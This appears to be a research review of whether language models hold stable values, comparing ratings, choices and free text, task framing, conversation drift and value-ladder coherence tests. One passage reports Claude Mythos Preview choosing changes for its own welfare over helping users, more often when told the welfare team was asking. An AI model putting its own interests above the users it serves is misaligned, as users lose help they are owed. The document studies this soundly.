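GLM-4.7-Flash's answers about a situation involving divorce varied widely with how it was asked. When it rated responses, it gave the highest score to one about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, it picked a different one in all eight comparisons that included that response. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney and making a plan to regain control.

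To test whether ratings predicted choices in general, the researchers scored each choice 1 if the model picked the response it had rated higher, 0 if it picked the lower-rated one, and 0.5 if it had rated them equally. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.5. Eighteen configurations produced too few usable answers for a score, mostly because base models did not follow the required format. The other 17 scored above 0.5 on all four datasets.

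Ten of the 17 models also met the criteria that the researchers had set in advance: at least 80% valid answers in every dataset, a statistically significant result and a consistent direction across datasets. The median score for the ten was about 0.73, and the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached 0.86. Ties pull these scores towards 0.5, so when the ratings differ, they may be better predictors than the scores suggest. The seven that failed don't provide evidence of inconsistency. For five of them, fewer than 70% of the ratings or of the choices were usable.

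The researchers also compared the values expressed in each kind of answer. They used software to label the texts with ten broad values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and power, and then ranked the values for each configuration and task. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across the 17 configurations with complete data, the median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text.

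These correlations are exploratory and deserve less weight than the result about predicting choices. None of the 35 configurations had enough labelled answers in all four datasets to pass the coverage rule for comparing values, and the main labelling software found no value in 47% of the free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore leave open whether the three tasks express the same values.

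The lower correlations for free text could also come partly from the labelling. Ratings and choices concern the same prewritten responses, so a labelling mistake by the software affects both rankings similarly. Free answers are new texts, and the software may make different mistakes with them. People found the labelling difficult too. The researchers collected three human annotations for each of 200 free answers, and the annotators agreed only moderately about which values were present.

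Order effects do not depend on labels. The order of the options influenced choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for this test, with ten leaning towards A and eight towards B. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that chose only by content would answer A half the time. Ministral 8B answered A about 66% of the time. A pair on which it chose the same response in both orders contributes one A and one B, so the surplus must come from pairs on which it answered A twice, which make up at least 31% of the total. A model with almost no overall lean may also give many order-dependent answers, because pairs answered A twice and pairs answered B twice cancel out.

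Finally, the researchers had each model choose between its own free answer and the prewritten responses. A comparison scored +1 if the model picked its own answer in both orders, −1 if it picked the other response in both, and 0 if the order changed its choice. All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test favoured their own answers, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79.

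This is the strongest sign of continuity between tasks in the study, but it may have little to do with values. A model could prefer its own answer because it is more detailed or written in a familiar style. Adding free answers written by other models to the comparison would help show whether a model favours its own position or just this kind of text.

### Do longer answers express the same values?

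People often want an explanation or a list of arguments from a chatbot, while most tests require a single letter or number. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They tested five families of small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, before and after post-training. The dilemmas came with labels from a list of 301 values. One dilemma is whether a woman should disclose her health status, which sets values such as honesty and courage against values such as privacy and independence.

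For the short answers, each model chose one of two actions. Nair and Wang then estimated its preferences with TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks players in team video games. They treated the values behind each action as a team, whose members' scores rose when the model chose that action. For the long answers, they asked each model to write five, ten or twenty arguments, starting with those that reflected its preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

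Preferences estimated from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers, though post-training made them somewhat more alike. Among the long answers, those with five arguments matched the longer ones less well than the longer ones matched each other. But the estimates differ in more than answer length. A value can appear early in a list because it is easy to explain, and TrueSkill credits every value on the winning side even if only one of them influenced the choice. The weak correlation shows that the two methods aren't interchangeable, but not how much of the gap reflects a change in preferences.

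In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four small models 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey. The models answered with a numerical score, either alone or after a justification. He also compared *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at each step, with repeated sampling. For each combination, he measured the mean squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answers and the average answers in several countries.

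When a Mistral model justified its scores, its distance from the American answers was 0.022 with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. For comparison, the distance was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. So the same model could look about as close to Americans as some other Western countries are, or much further from them than Iranians are from Germans, depending on the decoding method. Some of this difference probably comes from averaging, because the average of many sampled answers tends to avoid the extremes, as a national average does, while greedy decoding gives one answer per question.

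Even when a model's average answers are close to people's, its answers may not correlate with one another the way people's do. For example, a person with one religious opinion is more likely to hold certain others. Libovický compared these patterns of correlation between models and people. The Mistral model's pattern was 1.62 away from the human pattern with the settings that brought its average answers closest to the American ones, while the patterns of any two countries were at most 0.95 apart.

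### Principles, questionnaires and actions

A model can also endorse a principle and then choose against it. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which observers infer from choices. Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions on topics such as moral dilemmas, risk and fairness, along with concrete scenarios for each. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then counted how often its choices in the scenarios followed that principle. The average gap between the two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model with a gap of 0.37 might endorse a principle every time and follow it in 63% of the scenarios. The researchers excluded Claude because it gave many neutral replies, which left no clear principle to compare with its choices.

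Some of these gaps are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but chose not to swerve when there were two people in the way. Killing two to save five is a worse trade, so accepting one death doesn't commit anyone to accepting two. GPT-4.1 was also asked whether people in general prioritize looks over money when choosing a partner, which is a question about human behaviour. When asked to choose a date in the matching scenarios, it preferred the more attractive person as "Peter" and the higher earner as "Kate". This suggests a gender stereotype, but it doesn't show that the model broke a principle of its own.

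Comparing questionnaire answers with decisions avoids some of these problems because both can cover the same list of values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, a standard 40-item questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values. The models then chose actions in 3,000 situations taken from requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four actions, each expressing a different value. For each model, the researchers correlated the ten questionnaire scores with how often the model chose each value. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 human participants.

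Rewording the instructions affected the questionnaire more than the decisions. Across five versions, scores varied by an average of 9.3% for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the decisions. Translation made little difference, with a correlation of at least 0.954 between each model's scores on the English and Chinese questionnaires. The same values also ranked highest in different models, and the correlation between any two models' decisions was at least 0.99.

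Models from ten companies chose almost identically, and in nearly the same proportions as the average human participant (a correlation of 0.99), so their choices may depend mainly on the options they were given. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote the actions, and the one written to express power may often be bad advice for somebody with a family problem. A model that gives good advice would then rarely choose power, whatever its own priorities were. The figure of 0.32 is also less precise than it looks, because each correlation compares only ten pairs of numbers, and testing ten models adds little information if they all behave alike.

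### Error, several dispositions or no preference

The simplest explanation for all this disagreement is measurement error. A model might have a single ranking that each format records imperfectly. Random errors lower the correlation between two measures by a known amount:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the *reliabilities* of the two measures, meaning how strongly each would correlate with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, even two measures of the same thing will correlate at only 0.5. But the measures used by Huang and colleagues seem much more reliable than that, judging by the effects of translation and rewording. If both reliabilities were 0.95, the true correlation would be about 0.34, barely above the observed 0.32. Random error therefore can't explain most of the gap between the observed correlation and a perfect one. Systematic error still could, for instance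 if the quality of the advice determines which action a model picks.

Alternatively, rating, choosing and writing may draw on partly separate dispositions. Post-training could have taught a model to call many responses acceptable without teaching it which to choose when they conflict. We would then expect results to recur within each format but differ between formats, as in the comparison of questionnaires with actions. The dispositions would also overlap, since ratings predicted choices better than chance in every configuration where Chetvergov and colleagues could test this. If this is right, the question of how the model ranks honesty against kindness has a definite answer only after someone specifies the format.

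For some pairs of outcomes, a model may have no preference. If it picks option A even after the two outcomes are swapped, the label has determined its answer. When GPT-4o chose between a car and various sums of money, this happened with some sums but not others. A model can therefore have some preferences even if the format determines its answer in many close comparisons.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by reversing the order of the options, adding a neutral option and varying the stakes, then counting only the preferences that stay the same. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country fails this test once the model can answer "No preference", though its preference for a kayak over an asteroid impact would presumably pass.

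## Do its preferences change with the task and the conversation?

Unlike reversing a scale, a new task might give a model a reason to change its preferences. But a travel writer can recommend Switzerland to wealthy retirees and Peru to backpackers without changing her mind about either country. So if a model's choices change with the task, we need to know how much they change and whether its preferences have changed too.

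### Fifteen countries, five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues took two kinds of forced choice that earlier researchers had reported as stable and placed them inside writing tasks. A model made its choices while supposedly working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. One line before the question named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. In a fifth condition, called the neutral context, the model saw the question without these lines. It could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made over 1.2 million choices in total. The researchers repeated both experiments with single-letter answers and found the same broad patterns.

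One experiment revisited an audit of GPT-4o-mini that had found a consistent bias towards the Global North. Five models compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits, in five different contexts. Four traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, democracy and life expectancy, were matters of fact. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, making 300 tests in total. They ran similar tests for paraphrased questions and for different temperatures, but only on Llama 3.3 70B.

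| What changed | Model | Significant differences | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | All five | 111 of 300 | 37% |
| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | Llama 3.3 70B | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Llama 3.3 70B's rate for the task happens to match the five-model average, so the comparison is fair for that model, but it doesn't show that wording matters as little for the other four. At the usual threshold, about 5% of tests would be significant even if a change had no effect, so there is no sign that temperature mattered. For paraphrases, chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 30, and the three observed are too close to that to establish an effect.

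These percentages show how often the researchers could detect a difference, but not how big it was. As a partial measure of size, they compared the average ranks of countries in the Global North and the Global South. In a list of 15, the gap between the two groups changed between contexts by an average of 1.9 places on matters of taste and 0.4 on matters of fact. The direction of the bias also depended on the model. Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the Global South on matters of taste, unlike GPT-4o-mini in the original audit.

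### How a ranking can stay the same and still change

The other experiment repeated *Utility Engineering* on a smaller scale. The models compared every pair from a list of 50 outcomes, which covered human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own future. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate utility model for each context. Their three main results seem to contradict each other:

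- The rankings from any two contexts correlate at 0.96 on average.
- 60.8% of outcomes change rank significantly between at least two contexts.
- The ratio between two outcomes' utilities is 2.47 times as large in one context as in another, for the median pair of outcomes.

The correlation is high because it depends mostly on large moves. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

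where n is the number of outcomes and d is how many places each one moves. Suppose we divide a ranking of 50 outcomes into ten blocks of five and reverse the order inside every block. Each block's best outcome becomes its worst, yet ρ is still 0.98. To lower it much, a model would have to start preferring nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A correlation of 0.96 is compatible with typical moves of about four places, and the researchers report an average move of 2.5.

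The 60.8% figure is high partly because each outcome is compared across ten pairs of contexts, and a significant change of rank in any one pair is enough to count it. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% show such a change.

Exchange rates can change even when no outcome moves at all, because they depend on distances. Say "no change" has a utility of 0, and a model working on a news article gives 2 to preventing a death and 1 to receiving $1 million. In a Reddit post, it gives them 2 and 0.4. The order is the same, but the ratio has gone from 2 to 5. (These numbers are invented.)

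The figure of 2.47, however, averages the medians of five models, which range from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, and estimation error alone would create some gap between them. Two contexts picked at random typically differ by a factor of about 1.55. A ratio of utilities is also not an exchange rate in the sense that Mazeika and colleagues used. On their logarithmic curves, a life with twice the utility of $1 million need not be worth $2 million. Trhlik and colleagues infer from a 1.89-fold variation in the ratio that the price of a life can nearly double between contexts. Their data show that the ratio is unstable, but the price could change by much more or much less than that.

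Most of the instability is within domains. Outcomes about animals moved by an average of 3.1 places and those about human lives by 2.9, but world events moved by only 1.4. The researchers suggest that models are least stable where a question has no objective answer. But the world events also differ greatly from one another, while the 14 outcomes about human lives are either one death averted or one year of life added, in each of seven regions. If a model values all regions equally, these outcomes form two tied groups, and any small influence can reorder the outcomes within each group. This part of the instability may therefore resemble GPT-4o's ranking of countries, which disappeared when Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer.

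Other shifts are harder to explain as ties. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other contexts, including the neutral one. A safety team that tested only the neutral context would have concluded that Claude always ranks preventing the death higher.

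### Why a bare question is a context too

Every probability in the notation P(A ≻ B | w, c) depends on some context c, so we can't assume that the neutral context shows the model's own preferences and the other four distort them. Even a bare question followed by options A and B looks like a test or a questionnaire, and the human text used to train a model includes examples of how people answer those.

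Models seem to treat the bare question as a particular kind of situation. Their reasoning in this neutral context was formal, like an essay, and hedged more than in any other context. On the country questions, compared with their averages across the five contexts, all five models leaned further towards the Global North in the neutral context and further towards the Global South in the vlog script. On the utility questions, only the Reddit post differed more from the other contexts than the neutral context did. So the neutral context isn't a midpoint around which the others vary. An older study, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), found that when the prompt contained only a questionnaire, the simulated respondents were either nearly identical or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. Prompts that described a personality made each respondent more consistent.

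Most of the evidence for coherence in *Utility Engineering* comes from questions asked outside any task or conversation. It shows that models have coherent preferences in that context, but to learn what a model will choose while drafting a news article, researchers have to test it during that task.

### Does the model prefer it, or does it suit the post?

A model that picks content for a Reddit post may be predicting what Reddit users like, as the travel writer does with her readers. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not try to separate changes in preference from changes in the model's guess about what the user expects. They add that their claims about context hold either way, which is true if we only want to predict the model's choices. But the distinction matters a great deal for whether the model's values stay the same, because a single constant priority, such as "choose what suits the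 task", could produce five different rankings.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money higher when it was writing for Reddit. A person who owes a fortune makes a better story, and that seems a likelier reason for the change than a Reddit post making the model want debt.

Life expectancy in Japan is the same whoever is reading, and an answer about it expresses no preference. Yet 31% of the tests on factual traits found a significant difference between contexts, compared with 40% of the tests on matters of taste. The task must therefore affect answers in some way unrelated to values, which could also explain much of the effect on taste. Claude Sonnet 4.6 contributes heavily to this result, with differences in 14 of its 20 factual tests and 19 of its 40 tests on taste. For the other four models together, the rates are 21% and 38%, so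 their answers about taste were more sensitive to the task than their factual answers.

A researcher could go further and interrupt the writing with a choice that has no effect on the text. She might tell the model that its fee for the piece will go to one of two charities and ask it to pick one. If its pick also changed between a news article and a vlog script, the requirements of the writing task couldn't explain the change.

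Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a related test on Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's system card (2026), a report on its testing before release. The model saw pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and had to carry out the one it preferred. Anthropic then varied the instructions, for instance by asking casually, saying that other AI agents would complete the leftover tasks, or asking which task seemed most enjoyable. The resulting task rankings correlated with one another at between 0.73 and 0.89. But when the model had to choose the most helpful task, the resulting ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its preference ranking. The model's preferences were therefore not just estimates of what would help users most, though they could still be predictions of what people expect an AI character to enjoy.

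The same system card shows larger shifts on a more delicate subject. Claude Mythos Preview had suggested changes that Anthropic could make for its welfare. Anthropic asked whether it would rather have one of these changes or be slightly helpful to someone, for example by saving a user several hours of work. With a plain question, it chose the change 59% of the time. When the prompt began by saying that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, this rose to 83%, and when a note added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare, it rose to 91%. (One sentence in the card has the last two figures the other way round, but this order fits the rest of the card and the results for other Claude models.)

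Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Claude Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. As with Llama 3.3 70B, superficial changes had little effect and meaningful ones had a large effect. Changing who asks the question is meaningful. The welfare team presumably wants to hear about welfare, so the model may have been trying to please it. Or the model may have inferred that its answer would now make a difference, which would be a good reason to answer differently. We can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right.

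Some comparisons did stay the same. The framing did not change the ranking of the Claude models by how often they chose welfare changes. And under the welfare-team framing, Claude Mythos Preview chose the welfare change 83% of the time when the alternative was minor helpfulness, but only 12% of the time when the alternative was preventing a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult.

### What earlier conversation does

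The framings above add a sentence or two, while real conversations add pages of text, much of it unrelated to the user's next question. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested whether such text affects the values a model expresses. They had 21 models each chat briefly with a copy of itself about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, none of which is a reason to value tradition more or power less. Each model then answered a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values, which include tradition and power.

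The researchers measured two kinds of stability, both borrowed from psychology. *Ipsative stability*, or within-person stability, is how closely the order of an individual's values matches from one conversation to another. It would be high if a model ranked benevolence above tradition both after discussing chess and after telling a joke. *Rank-order stability* compares how individuals rank against each other on the same value. The researchers told each model to play characters from Tolkien's books, one at a time, and checked whether the same characters scored highest on, say, benevolence after every topic.

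Without a role, the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had an ipsative stability of 0.84. Llama 2 70B scored 0.47 with chat training and only 0.17 without it. Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base version, which suggests that post-training changes more than style. Models did worse when playing characters. Mixtral was again the most stable, but its rank-order stability was only 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for real people, and longer conversations reduced models' stability further. All 21 models are now several generations old, but the results still show that stability varies a lot between models and that a model can be fairly stable without a role yet have trouble keeping the characters it plays distinct.

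More recent models also change their answers when the earlier text is about the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked the same questions again. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change another's position over ten rounds. The reading and research conditions used 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control, and material by or about political and historical figures. The table shows how often each model's stated position changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on factual information.

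| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

GPT-5's 54.7% probably overstates how often a debate would change its answers in general. Geng and colleagues chose debate questions on which models from different companies tend to disagree, and answers to these are probably easier to change than most. They also assigned each model a side to defend, so a later answer may simply continue the role. We can't compare the debate column with the reading column because the questions were different. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions after doing research,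 so asking it a political question twice evidently doesn't produce many changes by itself.

Models moved towards the politics of the texts they read. Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones, probably because most models started out leaning progressive and had further to move. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author, describes Grok 4 as "trained" on conservative philosophy, but the text was only in the model's input, and its weights did not change.

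To find out which part of a text changed a model's position, the researchers also removed the sentences closest in meaning to each political topic. In a smaller test with ten topics, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% after reading them without those sentences. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information in it. But when they gave Grok 4 only the relevant sentences, it changed its position in 77% to 90% of cases, so either part of the text seems to have been enough.

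The researchers also had models carry out tasks by choosing among software tools, where each choice implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of these choices but only 24.9% of its stated positions, whereas GPT-5 changed a smaller share of its choices (40.6%) than of its stated positions. In the persuasion conversations, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing throughout. A developer who checks for drift by asking a model for its opinions could therefore miss a change in its behavior.

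It is less clear that these are changes in values. Like the shopper who switched to margarine, the model may have changed only a belief after reading a text, such as how many lives gun control saves. The political questions don't separate beliefs from priorities. Geng and colleagues also measured the changes immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether a shift would fade once the conversation moved to other subjects.

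### How far can a prompt push a model's values?

*Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of changing the value rankings of eight models, including direct instructions, personas, persuasion and scenarios. Scenarios worked best, and the rankings of larger models were much easier to change than those of smaller ones. This agrees with Trhlik and colleagues, whose smallest model was the least sensitive to the task and whose Claude model was the most sensitive. A plausible reason is that more capable models pick up more of what the context implies.

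In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for limits to this flexibility. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 36 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it control over a region's energy but damage its neighbours' environment, which sets power against universalism (concern for all people and for nature). GPT-4o wrote the individual questions and scored how strongly each answer expressed each value.

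Models expressed a value more strongly when prompted to argue for it than under a neutral prompt, and less strongly when prompted to argue for the other side. This pattern held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. It shows that the models follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of what they prefer when nobody assigns them a side.

Moving from a questionnaire to concrete conflicts is more informative because the prompt names no side to favour. In the conflicts, tradition and benevolence became more important relative to other values in all ten models, while conformity became less important in nine and universalism in eight. The models also resolved the conflicts in free text instead of rating statements, so some of this shift may come from the change in format. The researchers then told the models that they had to decide immediately and could not compromise. Security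 gained importance and hedonism lost importance in all ten models, while tradition, which had risen earlier, fell in nine. Since the models mostly moved in the same direction, these shifts are at least partly predictable from the situation.

Finally, the researchers invited the models to criticize each value. On average, the models turned against six of the ten, among them achievement, power and tradition. Self-direction and universalism kept a neutral or favourable score in every model. The models gave power and conformity slightly negative scores on average even when invited to praise them. These evaluations are better candidates for stable values than anything the role-playing prompts produced, because they persisted when the prompt encouraged the opposite view. But they concern each value on its own, not its priority relative to the others. Self-direction tended to lose priority under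 time pressure, although no model turned against it here.

Broad priorities also look fairly stable in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured five general values, such as social responsibility and risk-taking, with two sets of prompts, one from psychological tests and the other from attempts to provoke unsafe answers. Within each model, the two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average. Values ranked close together could still switch places, as Trhlik and colleagues found, despite this correlation or the 0.96 between contexts. Zhang and colleagues found a concentrated "value core" in their survey of 106 models, but they also write that no "single static vector" can describe a model's values accurately.

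## Does coherence still rise with capability on harder tests?

A ranking that fits a model's choices is weak evidence of values, because some utility function will fit any fixed set of choices that contains no cycles, whatever produced them. Ajayi and colleagues cite philosophers who argue that such functions are easy to find, and they apply this objection to *Utility Engineering*.

Mazeika and colleagues had partly answered it, since their utilities also predicted choices in pairs they had held back. But the outcomes in those pairs had already appeared in other pairs, so the test showed that the ranking extended to new comparisons, not to new outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues therefore created new outcomes by writing stronger and weaker versions of the old ones. If a model prefers ten minutes of happiness for a person to saving an alligator, it should also prefer ten minutes of greater happiness.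 If it chooses to save the alligator instead, yet prefers greater happiness to lesser, its preferences form a cycle.

### Value ladders

Each set of versions forms a *value ladder* with seven tiers, from least to most desirable. In an example from the slides by Ajayi and colleagues, tier 4 is the original outcome, "A human is happy for ten minutes." In tier 1, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and in tier 7, they feel more intense happiness than ever before.

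The researchers used 100 ladders and compared every tier with the same 30 fixed alternatives, ten times in each order. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picks the seven tiers of one ladder over one alternative. Their main measure, *strict monotonicity*, is the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model's curve fails if it drops at any step, however slightly, but ties are allowed. Suppose one model picks the seven tiers of happiness over the alligator in 0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 18 and 20 of the 20 trials for each tier. Its curve passes because it never drops. A model with counts of 0, 0, 10, 5, 10, 20 and 15 would fail, because its curve drops between tiers 3 and 4 and between tiers 6 and 7. These counts are invented, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for this comparison fell at the same two steps.

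On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows the six models that the researchers tested both without and with reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, a less strict measure that allows small drops.

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Upward trend, no reasoning | Upward trend, reasoning |
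| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Larger models do not consistently score higher on strict monotonicity. GPT-5.4 Mini outscores the larger Standard model in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not depend mainly on scale. They suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

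Larger models do seem to do better on an easier test in the same study. When the models compared two tiers of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and Standard scored 95.8%, 98.4% and 99.0% without reasoning, and 98.5%, 99.2% and 99.4% with it. So the largest of the three is the best at recognizing that more happiness is better than less, but not at applying this consistently when comparing happiness with something else, such as an alligator.

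### Can a coherent chooser fail?

Strict monotonicity would be a harsh test for anyone who chooses with some randomness. A coherent chooser's true chance of picking each tier might rise in ten-point steps, from 20% for tier 1 to 80% for tier 7. With 20 independent trials per tier, its count would still drop by chance at about one step in five, and about four-fifths of its curves would contain at least one drop. It would score about 19%, lower than all but one configuration in the study.

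Chance may not explain the models' failures. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model should give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same question. Ten repeats in one order then amount to little more than one trial, and most counts should be close to 0, 10 or 20. They report that win rates did tend to be near 0 or 1. Some randomness can remain, especially with reasoning, where a tiny numerical difference may change one token and everything after it. The paper defines two statistics to separate chance drops from real ones, but its results tables include neither.

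A temperature of zero also magnifies small shifts when two options are nearly tied, as it did with the reversed scales. A slight change of wording can flip all ten answers in one order, producing a drop of ten trials out of 20.

A chooser can even fit the Thurstonian model exactly and still fail, because some outcomes' utilities may vary more than others'. Suppose tier 4 has a mean 1 point above the alligator's and the two variances add up to 1. The chooser picks tier 4 over the alligator with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If tier 5 has a mean 1.2 points above the alligator's but the variances add up to 4, the probability is Φ(0.6), or 73%. The curve falls even though the chooser would pick tier 5 over tier 4 more often than not, because its mean is higher. This is not a cycle, because the chooser prefers both tiers to the alligator, and a cycle requires the curve to drop from above 50% to below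 it.

The test can also be too easy, because a flat curve passes. The earlier program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet could pass this way. Every tier of the happiness ladder begins with "A human", while the alternative begins with "1 alligator". If the program sorts digits before letters, it will pick the alligator against all seven tiers, and its curve of seven zeros will pass. It would do badly when comparing tiers with each other, but strict monotonicity alone isn't enough to rule it out.

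Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest strict score and unusually flat curves. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves never fall but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of all its curves pass without a clear rise. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that values any human happiness above any alligator should produce a flat curve at 100%. But models that find more comparisons close have more chances to fail, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean less coherent preferences. It would be fairer to compare models only on curves where the choice changes between tiers.

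### Softer measures of the same choices

The trend measure suggests a different ranking of the models, with Claude Opus 4.6 last and Nemotron 3 Super without reasoning first. Reasoning lowers the trend measure in all six models. Some of the gain in strict monotonicity may therefore come from flatter curves, as models become more decisive about each alternative regardless of the tier. But the significance test counts all 20 trials separately, so it overstates the evidence when ten of them are near copies.

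Another measure is how closely each curve resembles one that only rises or only falls. On average, the best-fitting curve of this kind explains 93% of the variation in win rates. Most failing curves must therefore have a clear overall direction, with limited exceptions.

Ajayi and colleagues also tested prediction directly. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the combinations of tier and alternative, and used it to predict the model's choices in the other 20%:

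Pr(model picks the tier) = σ(α + β(t − 4) + γ_c)

Here t is the tier, β measures how much each step up the ladder changes the choice, γ_c measures how hard alternative c is to beat, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researchers scored the formula by the probability that it rates a trial where the model picked the ladder outcome higher than one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.918 with the true tier labels and 0.664 with shuffled labels, and the true labels did significantly better in 95.1% of tests.

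This answers much of the original objection, because the patterns in the choices carry over to new combinations, and how good an outcome is helps predict which choice a model makes. But the formula would also succeed if a model consistently preferred the worse tiers, so the prediction score should be read alongside the direct comparisons between tiers. The results suggest that models usually respond to stronger versions of an outcome in the right direction, but with frequent local reversals that a single ranking doesn't explain.

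Reversals were more common in some subjects than others. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, and argue that imprecision would affect all subjects equally. But imprecision would cause more reversals where options are close in value, and saving a species may beat most alternatives at every tier. The categories are also small, with four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom, and one for religion, another weak category.

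### Did models write a fair test?

Claude Opus 4.6 chose which property of each outcome to vary and wrote the six new tiers. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders, of which 100 were kept. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, which might be partly because it finds the order of ladders it wrote more natural than other models do. But all the models that compared tiers directly largely agreed with the intended order, and the lowest accuracy was 90.8%, for Ministral 3B. GPT-5.4 Standard agreed with the intended order in 99.0% of direct comparisons but scored only 41.3% on strict monotonicity, so disagreement about the order can't explain the gap.

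A more serious problem is that a step up the ladder may change something besides the intended property. GPT-5.5 checked all 146 ladders for this. Only nine clearly passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers did not drop ladders for being inconclusive. The style also changes at tier 4, which is the short original sentence, while the other tiers are new. In the happiness ladder, tier 3 has 22 words and tier 4 has seven. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve falls between these two tiers, so the model may have responded to the fuller description rather than the amount of happiness.

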